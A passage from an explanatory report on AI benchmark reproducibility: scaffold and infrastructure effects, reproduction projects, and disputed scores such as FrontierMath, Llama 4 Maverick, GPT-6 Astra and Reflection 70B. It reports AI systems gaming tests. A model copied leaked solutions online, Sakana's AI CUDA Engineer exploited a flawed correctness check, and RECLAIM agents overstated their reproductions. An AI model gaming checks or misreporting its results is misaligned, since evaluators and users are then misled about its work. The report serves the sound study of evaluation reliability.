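*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for three open models, each tested in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. Inkling was the weakest of the three, and Epoch AI also found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

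The newer experiments suggest that many earlier estimates of scaffold effects partly reflected chance and differences in budget. Scaffolds still matter, because a badly connected one can invalidate a test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

### Memory, internet access and marking

When a model works on a computer during a test, the computer can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded its recommended amount even briefly,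 while the leaderboard's system allowed short excesses.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource limits. Tripling the recommended limit cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not change the score significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors to 0.5% and put the score 6 points above the strictest setting. Most of the increase came from new approaches that the extra memory made possible, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

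Leaving crashed runs out of the score assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, while counting them as failures assumes that they would all have failed. The second assumption was more accurate for Anthropic's crashes, because difficult tasks and unsuccessful approaches used more memory. The first is more plausible for refused requests, which have little to do with the difficulty of the question.

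Infrastructure can also prevent tasks from running. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it would have solved. That range is too small to explain a 10-point gap, but large enough to change the ranking of two models with close scores.

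Internet access can have a much larger effect, because many programming benchmarks use real repairs whose solutions are online. In an audit of 731 tasks, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the website hosting the solutions, the model still solved only 237 of those 351. The other 114 account for almost 16 points of its original score. If a developer allowed internet access and a tester didn't, the tester's lower score would be the better measure of programming ability.

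The marking can be wrong too. Dan and colleagues found that the old marking program could not apply its tests if the model had edited certain files that the tests also changed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way before the repair and none after it. Some instructions also left out things that the tests required. The team repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, 18 of which every configuration had previously failed. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of the 27.

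### The factors ranked by size

For each factor, the table gives the largest effect in these experiments and a more typical one, in percentage points. The ranking is rough because the experiments used different models and tests.

| What changed | Largest effect | More ordinary effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 54 with a poor connection to the test; 29 with different budgets | Within 5 in eight of twelve comparisons (Liu and Han) |
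| Output limit | 42 (*Inference for Reasoning Models*) | About 1 once most answers fit |
| Inference engine | 17 (Pape and colleagues) | About 3 |
| Internet access | 16 (Dan and colleagues) | None if the solutions aren't online |
| Temperature | 15 on small tests (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | From 0 to 11 on 500 tasks |
| Provider | 9.5 on one small test (*Token Arena*) | About 5 on a combination of tests |
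| Processors and rounding | Standard deviation of 9 on 30 problems (Yuan and colleagues) | Standard deviation of about 1 on 500 problems |
| Memory and processing power | 6 (Anthropic) | 1 or 2 |
| Prompt wording and temperature on GPQA Diamond | 6, not significant (Epoch AI) | Similar to a rerun |
| Nothing, only a rerun | 15 on 30 problems | 2 to 6 on 500 tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) |

Epoch AI similarly considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up a test, and the provider the most important in getting access to the model.

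A different scaffold, a low output limit, a faulty provider or internet access could each explain the whole gap between the developer's 70 and the tester's 60 on programming tasks. Memory limits probably couldn't explain it alone, but several small effects can add up. A gap of 40 points is far more likely to come from a broken procedure than from any reasonable difference in settings, so the tester should first look for cut-off answers and badly connected software. Almost anything in the table could explain a gap of 2 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

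Most of the technical faults lower scores. Dropped connections, cut-off answers and crashes rarely turn a failure into a success, so a tester with a new and poorly checked set-up will tend to get a lower score than the developer even if the developer's claim is true. Leaked solutions and weak marking raise scores. If the developer's score is higher, the tester should check their own set-up for faults that lower scores and the developer's for faults that raise them.

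### Finding the cause of a particular gap

These experiments show that a setting can cause a gap, but they don't show what caused a particular gap. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. It believes different settings caused the difference, but says the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. The later experiment with gpt-oss can't identify the cause, because it used another model and found no significant effect of either setting.

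Finding out whether the scaffold explains a particular gap requires running the same model on the same tasks several times in each scaffold, because a gap can also close by chance.

Even a direct test may leave the cause uncertain. Liu and Han suspected that OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B because it stopped when an answer reached the output limit, while Claude Code asked the model to continue. The records supported this: 34 OpenCode runs had ended at the limit, and 33 of them had failed. When they raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time, so the output limit is the most likely explanation for OpenCode's low score, but it is not established.

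## What large reproduction projects found

The cause of a single low score may never become clear, but a project that makes dozens or hundreds of attempts can count how often each kind of failure occurs. Most of these projects tried to reproduce research papers rather than model scores, but their testers ran into many of the obstacles that could lead to a score of 60 when the reported score was 70.

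### RECLAIM's 400 attempts

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents each try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent received the paper, whatever its authors had released, and a budget of computing time. For 34 papers the release was complete. For 33 the agent had to train the model itself, and for the other 33 it had to write the code as well. The researchers chose every target result before the agents started. For 62 papers the target was a specific value, and an agent's result counted as a match if it fell within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% if the paper stated none.

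A language model then read the logs and outputs and graded each run from 0 to 10. Grades of 8 or more mean "reproduced", 6 and 7 "partial", and 2 to 5 "not reproduced". A run with no evidence that any code ran gets a 1 and the verdict "unverifiable". A run is disqualified with a 0 for a serious breach, such as copying the answer from the paper. Three people graded the same runs and mostly agreed about which ones were reproductions.

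These grades measure the agent's work, so a low grade isn't strong evidence against a paper. An agent that writes its own version of a method and never checks it gets about a 4, and an agent that does nothing gets a 1, but neither has tested the paper's claim.

The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts, or 18%. Salunkhe and colleagues also used a language model to label the main outcome of each run:

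| Main outcome | Runs | Evidence about the paper's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 72 | Supports it |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 | May count against it |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 | Little |
| Ran a different experiment | 46 | None |
| Measured the wrong model, dataset or version | 38 | None |
| Stopped before producing a number | 31 | None |
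| Could not get the software to build or work | 24 | None |
| Never started the experiment | 13 | None |
| Missed, then reported a number supplied with the code | 9 | May count against it |
| No label | 28 | Unknown |

(The table has 72 reproductions instead of 73 because one confirmed run has the label for a wrong model or version.)

Only 76 of the 327 unsuccessful attempts were labeled as sound experiments that did not reproduce the reported result. Another 68 never produced a valid number. Most of the rest failed because of something the agent did.

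Even the 76 misses don't show that 76 results were wrong. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate the agents' mistakes from the effects of random seeds and hardware. A 5% tolerance can also be too strict for a single run, since it allows a difference of only 3.5 points on a score of 70. If a model's true success rate is 70%, two independent runs of 100 tasks will fall within 3.5 points of each other only about 41% of the time.

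DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of the same papers on which MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced only 10, so DeepSeek obtained at least 17 results that MiniMax failed to reproduce. The agents also gave up early, using an average of only 29% of their computing budget in unsuccessful attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so stronger agents might fail much less often.

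Some faults were in the released code. One paper specified a value of 0.9 for a setting, but its training program ignored this and used 0.5 without an error message. A tester who ran the supplied command unchanged would therefore have unknowingly tested a different configuration. After Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 corrected the program, the average over five runs was 98.90, compared with the 98.89 reported in the paper.

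The agents' own verdicts were unreliable in both directions. MiniMax claimed 43 reproductions, of which the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek claimed only 19, but the auditor found 27.

### Thirty well-known AI papers

Human testers also run out of time and information. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They allowed up to 40 hours for each and did not contact the original researchers. They never started on eight papers because they couldn't get the required data or hardware. Of the other 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly. Six attempts failed, and five gave no result because the team completed none of the experiments.

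The team finished every experiment in only three papers. It did not finish 12 because it ran out of time, four because code was missing, and three because the descriptions were unclear. A paper counts as failed if every completed experiment failed, however few there were. For three of the six failed papers, the team completed only one experiment, out of totals of 14, 6 and 4. Similarly, one paper counts as reproduced on the basis of one completed experiment out of ten, and another counts as partly reproduced although seven of its eight completed experiments failed.

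Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 that came with data alone (33%). With so few papers, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

The most common problem was a vague description of the implementation, which affected twelve papers, but the team still reproduced some of them. In five papers, the dataset online did not match the one described, and the team reproduced none of those. The equivalent in AI testing is a benchmark whose tasks have changed since the developer ran it. A tester can check for such changes before running anything.

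A failure rate also depends on who attempts the reproduction. Edward Raff had earlier reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. As Gundersen and colleagues point out, he worked over several years on methods related to his own software library, and what he learned from one paper could help with the next. He also used a different standard, counting a paper as reproduced if he could reproduce 75% of its claims, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

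### Cancer experiments that never reached a result

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. It completed 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team published peer-reviewed plans for 87 experiments and started 76 of them. Counting every unfinished experiment as a failure would mean that 74% of the planned replications failed without producing a result.

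No original paper described any of the 193 experiments completely enough for the team to repeat it without asking questions. For 32% of the experiments, the original researchers gave no help or didn't reply. Two-thirds of the experiments that the team started needed changes to the approved plan, and the team could make all of those changes in only 41% of those cases.

One original study had reported that killing the blood-vessel cells that develop from a brain tumour makes the tumour shrink. To test this, the replication team first needed at least 80% of its cancer cells to express an added gene. It never reached 80%, even with new cells and advice from the original researchers, and eventually stopped. Errington and colleagues write that such a failure leaves the original claim untested rather than falsified, but can still raise doubts if it suggests that the original method could not have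 worked as described.

Other experiments produced results that could not settle the original claims. In *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report that a test of whether cells form colonies in a gel was uninterpretable, probably because the cells had grown on the dish underneath. In another experiment, about 6% of cancer cells survived a drug, compared with 0.3% in the original. Multiplying the dose by ten reduced survival to about 1%. The team stopped work before deciding whether a faithful replication should use the original dose or whatever dose had the original effect.

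Some completed studies also had unclear results. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* reports the outcomes of the project's first 11 published replication studies. Four reproduced important parts of the original, three had mixed results, two failed, and two could not be interpreted.

### Success rates depend on the criterion

Even for the 50 completed experiments, the success rate depends on how success is defined. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, applied several criteria to the positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers. The new result was in the same direction as the original for 79% of these effects, fell within the original's prediction interval for 58%, and was both statistically significant and in the same direction for 43%. The original effect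 lay within the replication's confidence interval for 18%.

Of 97 replicated effects, 94 were smaller than the originals, a pattern no single replication could have shown. If the original estimates had been accurate, only about half would have been smaller. The original researchers may have published mainly their most striking results, or the replicating laboratories may have carried out unfamiliar procedures less well. The second explanation is less plausible as a full explanation, because replications did not consistently succeed more often when the original researchers had shared materials or given better explanations.

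Researchers often don't state the criterion they use to decide whether a replication succeeded. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi, 2026) reviewed ten replication studies from 2021 to 2025. Six clearly stated the basis for their verdict, three did not, and one was unclear. One study declared success based on expert judgement without giving criteria. Another compared correlations but never said how large a difference would count as failure. None used prediction intervals, which are suited to testing whether two uncertain results are compatible.

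Ten studies are too few to estimate how common these habits are, but they show why a tester can't just add up published verdicts. Destefanis and colleagues also cite an earlier review, co-written by Shepperd, in which replications involving the original researchers reported confirmation about eight times as often as independent ones. Differences in procedure and more lenient criteria may each explain part of that gap.

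### Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Reproduction looks much more successful when the claim is a developer's score on a simple test. Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, the test of 198 science questions, with its own result. (The published score for Mistral Large came from a third party whose result the company had endorsed.)

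| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

No gap between a reported score and its reproduction reaches 3 points. The average gap is 0.7 points, and none is statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. Its significance test could detect only gaps of at least about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, so it could have missed small exaggerations, but it would have detected one of 10 points.

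These claims are easy to check because the test needs no scaffold. The comparison also covers only the best model Epoch AI had tested from each developer, so it leaves out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI scored 10 points below Anthropic's figure on the same test. On harder tests with small models, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that several published gains nearly vanished.

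### Using these rates to judge a new failure

RECLAIM's agents failed in 82% of their attempts, but this doesn't mean that a claim is 82% likely to be false if an agent fails to reproduce it. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Bayes's theorem, that 80% of the claims are true and that attempts on false claims fail 95% of the time. Attempts on true claims must then have failed 78% of the time to give the overall rate of 82%. Since failure is almost as common for true claims as for false ones, an agent's failure alone should lower the probability that a claim is true only from 0.80 to 0.77.

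A failed attempt is more informative when we know how it failed. Among runs with the right experiment and an honest report, 76 failed to reproduce the result and 72 succeeded. If true and false claims are equally likely to reach that stage, the same calculation lowers belief in the claim from 0.80 to 0.63 after a failure. If the software never installed, belief should stay close to 0.80. A tester who reports only "failed to reproduce" therefore leaves out most of the evidence.

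The rates can also help a tester decide what to check first, such as the version of the tasks and whether the attempt ran the right experiment. They can't identify the fault in a particular attempt, and they apply only to similar attempts. Judging by Epoch AI's eight comparisons, a 10-point gap on GPQA Diamond would be unusual and would need an explanation. If a tester has to rebuild a developer's unpublished scaffold, the closest comparison may be the RECLAIM papers without code, where the agents succeeded in 10% of attempts. None of these projects measured how often outsiders can match developers' scores on long programming tasks.

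A tester's own record is more useful. Suppose a tester has reproduced 19 of 20 undisputed scores in one set-up, which suggests that a true claim fails there about 5% of the time. A failure on the next claim would lower the probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to about 0.17. As with calibration on an older model, this holds only if the new test requires nothing from the set-up that the first 20 did not.

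## Disputed AI scores, case by case

Developers, testers and users sometimes argue publicly over a single AI score until someone works out why the results differ. These disputes are much better documented than a single entry in a large reproduction project. In most of the cases below, both scores were genuine but came from different models, settings or tests. In two cases, the developer's own measurement was wrong. In the last case, the two sides disagree about whether the testers followed the right procedure.

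### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had reached 2%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said in the announcement that this was an internal result obtained with a very large amount of computing. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath, tested the released model and found that it solved about 10%.

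A similar gap had already appeared with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python, but Epoch AI got 11%. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. For o3, Q is about 17, above the threshold of 3.84.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's scores differed from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, let the models compute for longer, or tested them on different problems, since it used an early set of 180 and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

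The choice of problems can't fully explain the gap between o3-mini's scores, at least if all 180 early problems stayed in the later collection. Solving 32% of 180 means solving about 58. Epoch AI's set of 290 excludes ten problems that it had made public. Even if o3-mini had solved all ten of those and failed every newly added problem, it would still have solved about 48 of the 290, or 17%, which is well above 11%.

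Computing time is a more plausible explanation. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models kept running out. Its earlier tests of o3 and o3-mini therefore had a limit of about 100,000. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, saw the records of OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run and reported that the model reasoned for far longer than any customer could make it, and often used the time to catch its own mistakes.

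*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) describes how o3-mini failed on school competition problems that the essay's author, a former olympiad medallist, could solve in ninth grade. The author suspected that FrontierMath was easier than it looked because its problems require a number or formula as the answer, not a proof. After hearing from Glazer, the author added a note that longer reasoning helped more than expected, but kept most of the argument. The two explanations are compatible, since Glazer's concerns why OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores, while the essay's concerns what either score shows about mathematical ability in general.

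Another reason o3's scores differed was that the model had changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs its own reasoning tests, had tested the December version. It said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse on ARC Prize's tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark scores might differ.

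Non-reproduction was the right label when Epoch AI published its 10% score, and it still is. The test was valid, but it used a different model and less computing, so OpenAI's internal result may well be true. The 10% does contradict a broader claim that many people took from the announcement, that the o3 they could eventually buy would solve a quarter of such problems under ordinary conditions. OpenAI gave them some warning, since its charts for both models also showed a second, lower score of around 10% or less. In Epoch AI's tests, the released o3 ranked third among OpenAI's own models, behind o4-mini and o3-mini (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*).

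No third party could settle the dispute, because almost none had access to the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test. The problems were also unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. In the main part of the test, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. The errors affected both sides, so they probably don't explain the gap, but they make all four scores less meaningful. A rerun on the corrected problems would be a new measurement and could not show who was right in 2025.

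### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced that one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. On LMArena, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta's announcement mentioned that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

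Users noticed that the experimental version, unlike the downloadable one, gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests to show what voters had liked. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to please voters. When LMArena then added the downloadable Maverick, it ranked about 32nd.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged" a little, and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was in a position to know, but he did not run the Llama team, and by then he had left the company after disagreeing with its direction.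 His account fits what LMArena had already shown about one benchmark, but no published records support it for the others.

LMArena did measure the rating of 1417. Most readers took the announcement to mean that the Maverick they could download was the second-best model on the site, but nobody had tested that claim until LMArena tested the downloadable model. It placed 32nd, which contradicts the claim. If LeCun is right, the problem goes beyond this rating, because a buyer who reads a table of scores assumes that one model achieved all of them. A tester could then reproduce each score with the right version and still find no single version that does as well as the table.

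### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well by finishing them in few moves compared with people. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9%. The same day, ARC Prize, which makes the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scores 99.9% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the standard scaffold.

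The adapted scaffold differs in how the model remembers what it has done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the difference five weeks earlier, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old moves with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

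OpenAI argued that its customers use both settings, so a test without them doesn't measure the product they buy. ARC Prize wanted one simple scaffold for all companies so that scores would be comparable. Its co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, but accepted general settings open to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. By the time Astra appeared, the two sides had agreed on a procedure for each kind of score.

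ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each scaffold:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort level changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard scaffold, but by only about 3 with the adapted one. Apparently, a model that has kept its earlier reasoning benefits little from more effort on each move. The adapted runs were also cheaper at every effort level. The best one cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

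The table probably explains why OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists in advance and 99.9% in the published version. Forlini found this discrepancy, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions it as one of several in OpenAI's data. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states in the announcement that it reports the best score at any effort. Most likely, somebody replaced the maximum-effort score with the better score from high effort. If so, the 99.9% is a small exaggeration, because it is the best of six results that average 98.3%.

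An outside tester obtained the claimed 99.9% under the conditions stated in a footnote to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the claim was reproduced on the day OpenAI made it. The 62.7% is not a failed reproduction, because it contradicts only the claim that Astra scores 99.9% whatever the scaffold. Live Science reports a complaint that the score relied on a proprietary scaffold and on heavy optimization of prompts. ARC Prize's description doesn't support the complaint about prompts, because the adapted scaffold changes the model's memory and gives it no hints about the games. On the complaint that the scaffold is proprietary, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the settings are documented and that any developer can use them, though only with OpenAI's models.

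The comparison with other models was less sound, because OpenAI's results table had no fair counterpart to Astra's 99.9%. The table listed that score next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TNW, which admits it repeated the comparison, notes that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in that scaffold, so the improvement is still very large. OpenAI had its own result of 38.3% for Sol with the two settings switched on, but this was on the public games, and ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set.

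ARC Prize now reports both scores separately and labels each with its scaffold. In November 2026 it tested the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes scores of 100% with the adapted scaffold and 70.3% with the standard one. The adapted run cost $4,100, down from about $19,000. The scores were still 30 points apart, but they caused little argument this time because readers could see from the start what each one measured.

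### Claims that changed after publication

Other scores in the Astra announcement were harder to check because OpenAI kept changing them. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it invents things, was first listed as 4.2%, then as 2%, and a day later as 4.2% again. OpenAI also changed Sol's score on a recent set of computer-security tasks from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and the page now gives 5.5%.

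The most striking change was to the score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, its score fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% by the next day, and has since returned to 87.8%. After the corrections of June 2026, this part has only 41 private problems, so the scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 solved problems. A rerun could easily change the count by a few problems. OpenAI suggested this when it told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version, the scaffold and the run.

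Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are normal because the model and its settings often change until the last days before a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious and described "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for rerunning tests under different conditions to get better scores. The record doesn't show which view is right about Astra. Some changes favoured OpenAI, but others raised the scores of Anthropic's models, and several of the most favourable ones didn't last.

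The reported hallucination rate to reproduce was 2% on the evening of the launch and 4.2% the next day. Nobody outside OpenAI could try to reproduce either figure because the test is internal, so the claim has no outcome label. Reuel and Hardy found that the technical documentation barely describes the test and doesn't give the number of questions.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and other comparisons between different tests

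Sometimes an outside evaluation looks like a reproduction attempt but uses different tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's tests only partly overlapped with DeepSeek's, and some were private, so this conclusion does not establish whether the scores DeepSeek had published were accurate.

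On the tests that both DeepSeek and CAISI ran, their scores can agree or conflict. DeepSeek had made no claims about the private tests for CAISI to contradict. An estimate of how many months a model is behind also differs from a score, because it depends on which tests are combined and how fast the leading models were improving at the time. DeepSeek's scores could all be correct and the model could still be eight months behind, if it does worse on the tests that DeepSeek didn't report.

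The solutions to private tests can't have leaked into the training data, which is a clear advantage, but a low score on them has several possible explanations. If all models do worse on a private test than on a similar public one, the private test is harder. If the scores of DeepSeek's model drop far more than those of its rivals, its public scores probably overstate its abilities. DeepSeek has published the model, so anyone can repeat the public part of this comparison, but only CAISI can repeat the private part.

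Live Science's article on Astra mistakenly treats different tests as one. It reports that findings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis "contradict" OpenAI's results, because Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, no better than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI's own table lists 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on the same index, so the two organizations agree on this result. The large gains OpenAI reported were on other tests. Similarly, Astra hallucinated in 4.2% of cases on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on Artificial Analysis's, but these tests have little in common beyond the word "hallucination". Both found a large improvement over Sol, which had scored 12.2% and 92% respectively.

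### Reflection 70B and the AI CUDA Engineer

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the small company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he said had learned to detect and correct its own mistakes. The announced scores included 89.9% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, 79.7% on the mathematics test MATH and 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

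One of these scores was suspicious before anyone had run the model. Hugh Zhang, an AI researcher, said that more than 1% of the answers in the GSM8K key are probably wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly would therefore score below 99%.

Artificial Analysis tested the published model and found it worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and gave testers private access to a version running on a server. That version did much better, though not as well as Shumer had claimed. But Artificial Analysis couldn't tell which model was answering, and some users suspected that the server was forwarding their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

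At this stage the outcome was undefined. The first test had used a model that its maker disowned, and the second had used a model that nobody could identify, so neither could confirm or refute the claim. Many people had already concluded that the whole thing was a fraud. It was reasonable to suspect Shumer of that, but the suspicion didn't settle whether the scores were real.

About a month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem with the model, the data and the test code. He denied that the server had ever used Claude. He had also found a bug in the original test code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated the scores on the two mathematics tests. In his new runs the model scored about 71% on MATH instead of 79.7%, and about 95% on GSM8K instead of 99.2%. On MMLU it scored about 91%, slightly above the original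 claim.

The post-mortem, which came from the developer's side, moved the two mathematics scores from undefined to contradicted. The MMLU score remains unsettled, because although it has some support, that support comes from someone who had an interest in the result. The bug also doesn't explain why the first upload did so badly.

The second dispute lasted about a day. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and gradually improve small programs for graphics processors. Sakana reported that many of these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. It also published the programs, and outsiders immediately started running them.

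A user known as main_horse noticed that one program passed the correctness check without doing the computation. The test first computed the right answer with the standard version and then ran the new program. The new program seemed to receive memory that still held the right answer, so it could return that answer as its own result. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, reported that a program with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version. He added that Sakana's measurements had been inconsistent, which should have been a warning.

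Sakana confirmed the flaw, apologized and said that its system had found other ways to exploit the test. It later published a version of the benchmark with stricter checks. The exploits arose without anyone at Sakana planning them, because the system kept whichever programs scored best, and a program that exploits a hole in the test scores better than any that does the task as intended.

The dispute over Sakana's reported speed-ups was a contradiction from the start. The speed of a finished program varies little from run to run, so one careful measurement can show that a 150-fold speed-up isn't there. Because the flaw was in the test itself, it also cast doubt on the test's other results, including those for programs that nobody had checked yet. A tester who copied Sakana's procedure, including the flaw, would have reproduced the speed-ups.

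### Google's chip-placement method

The longest dispute concerns a method rather than a single model. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large components of a computer chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers. The system uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good layouts. Google didn't publish the chip designs it used, but later released a version of the code.

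In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, including Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, published an attempt to reproduce Google's results. They rebuilt missing parts of the code and made their own test designs. They then compared Google's method with a commercial tool, human experts and simulated annealing, an old technique that starts from some arrangement and tries random changes. Google's method generally did worse than the alternatives. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, reached a harsher conclusion in a critique of the *Nature* paper.

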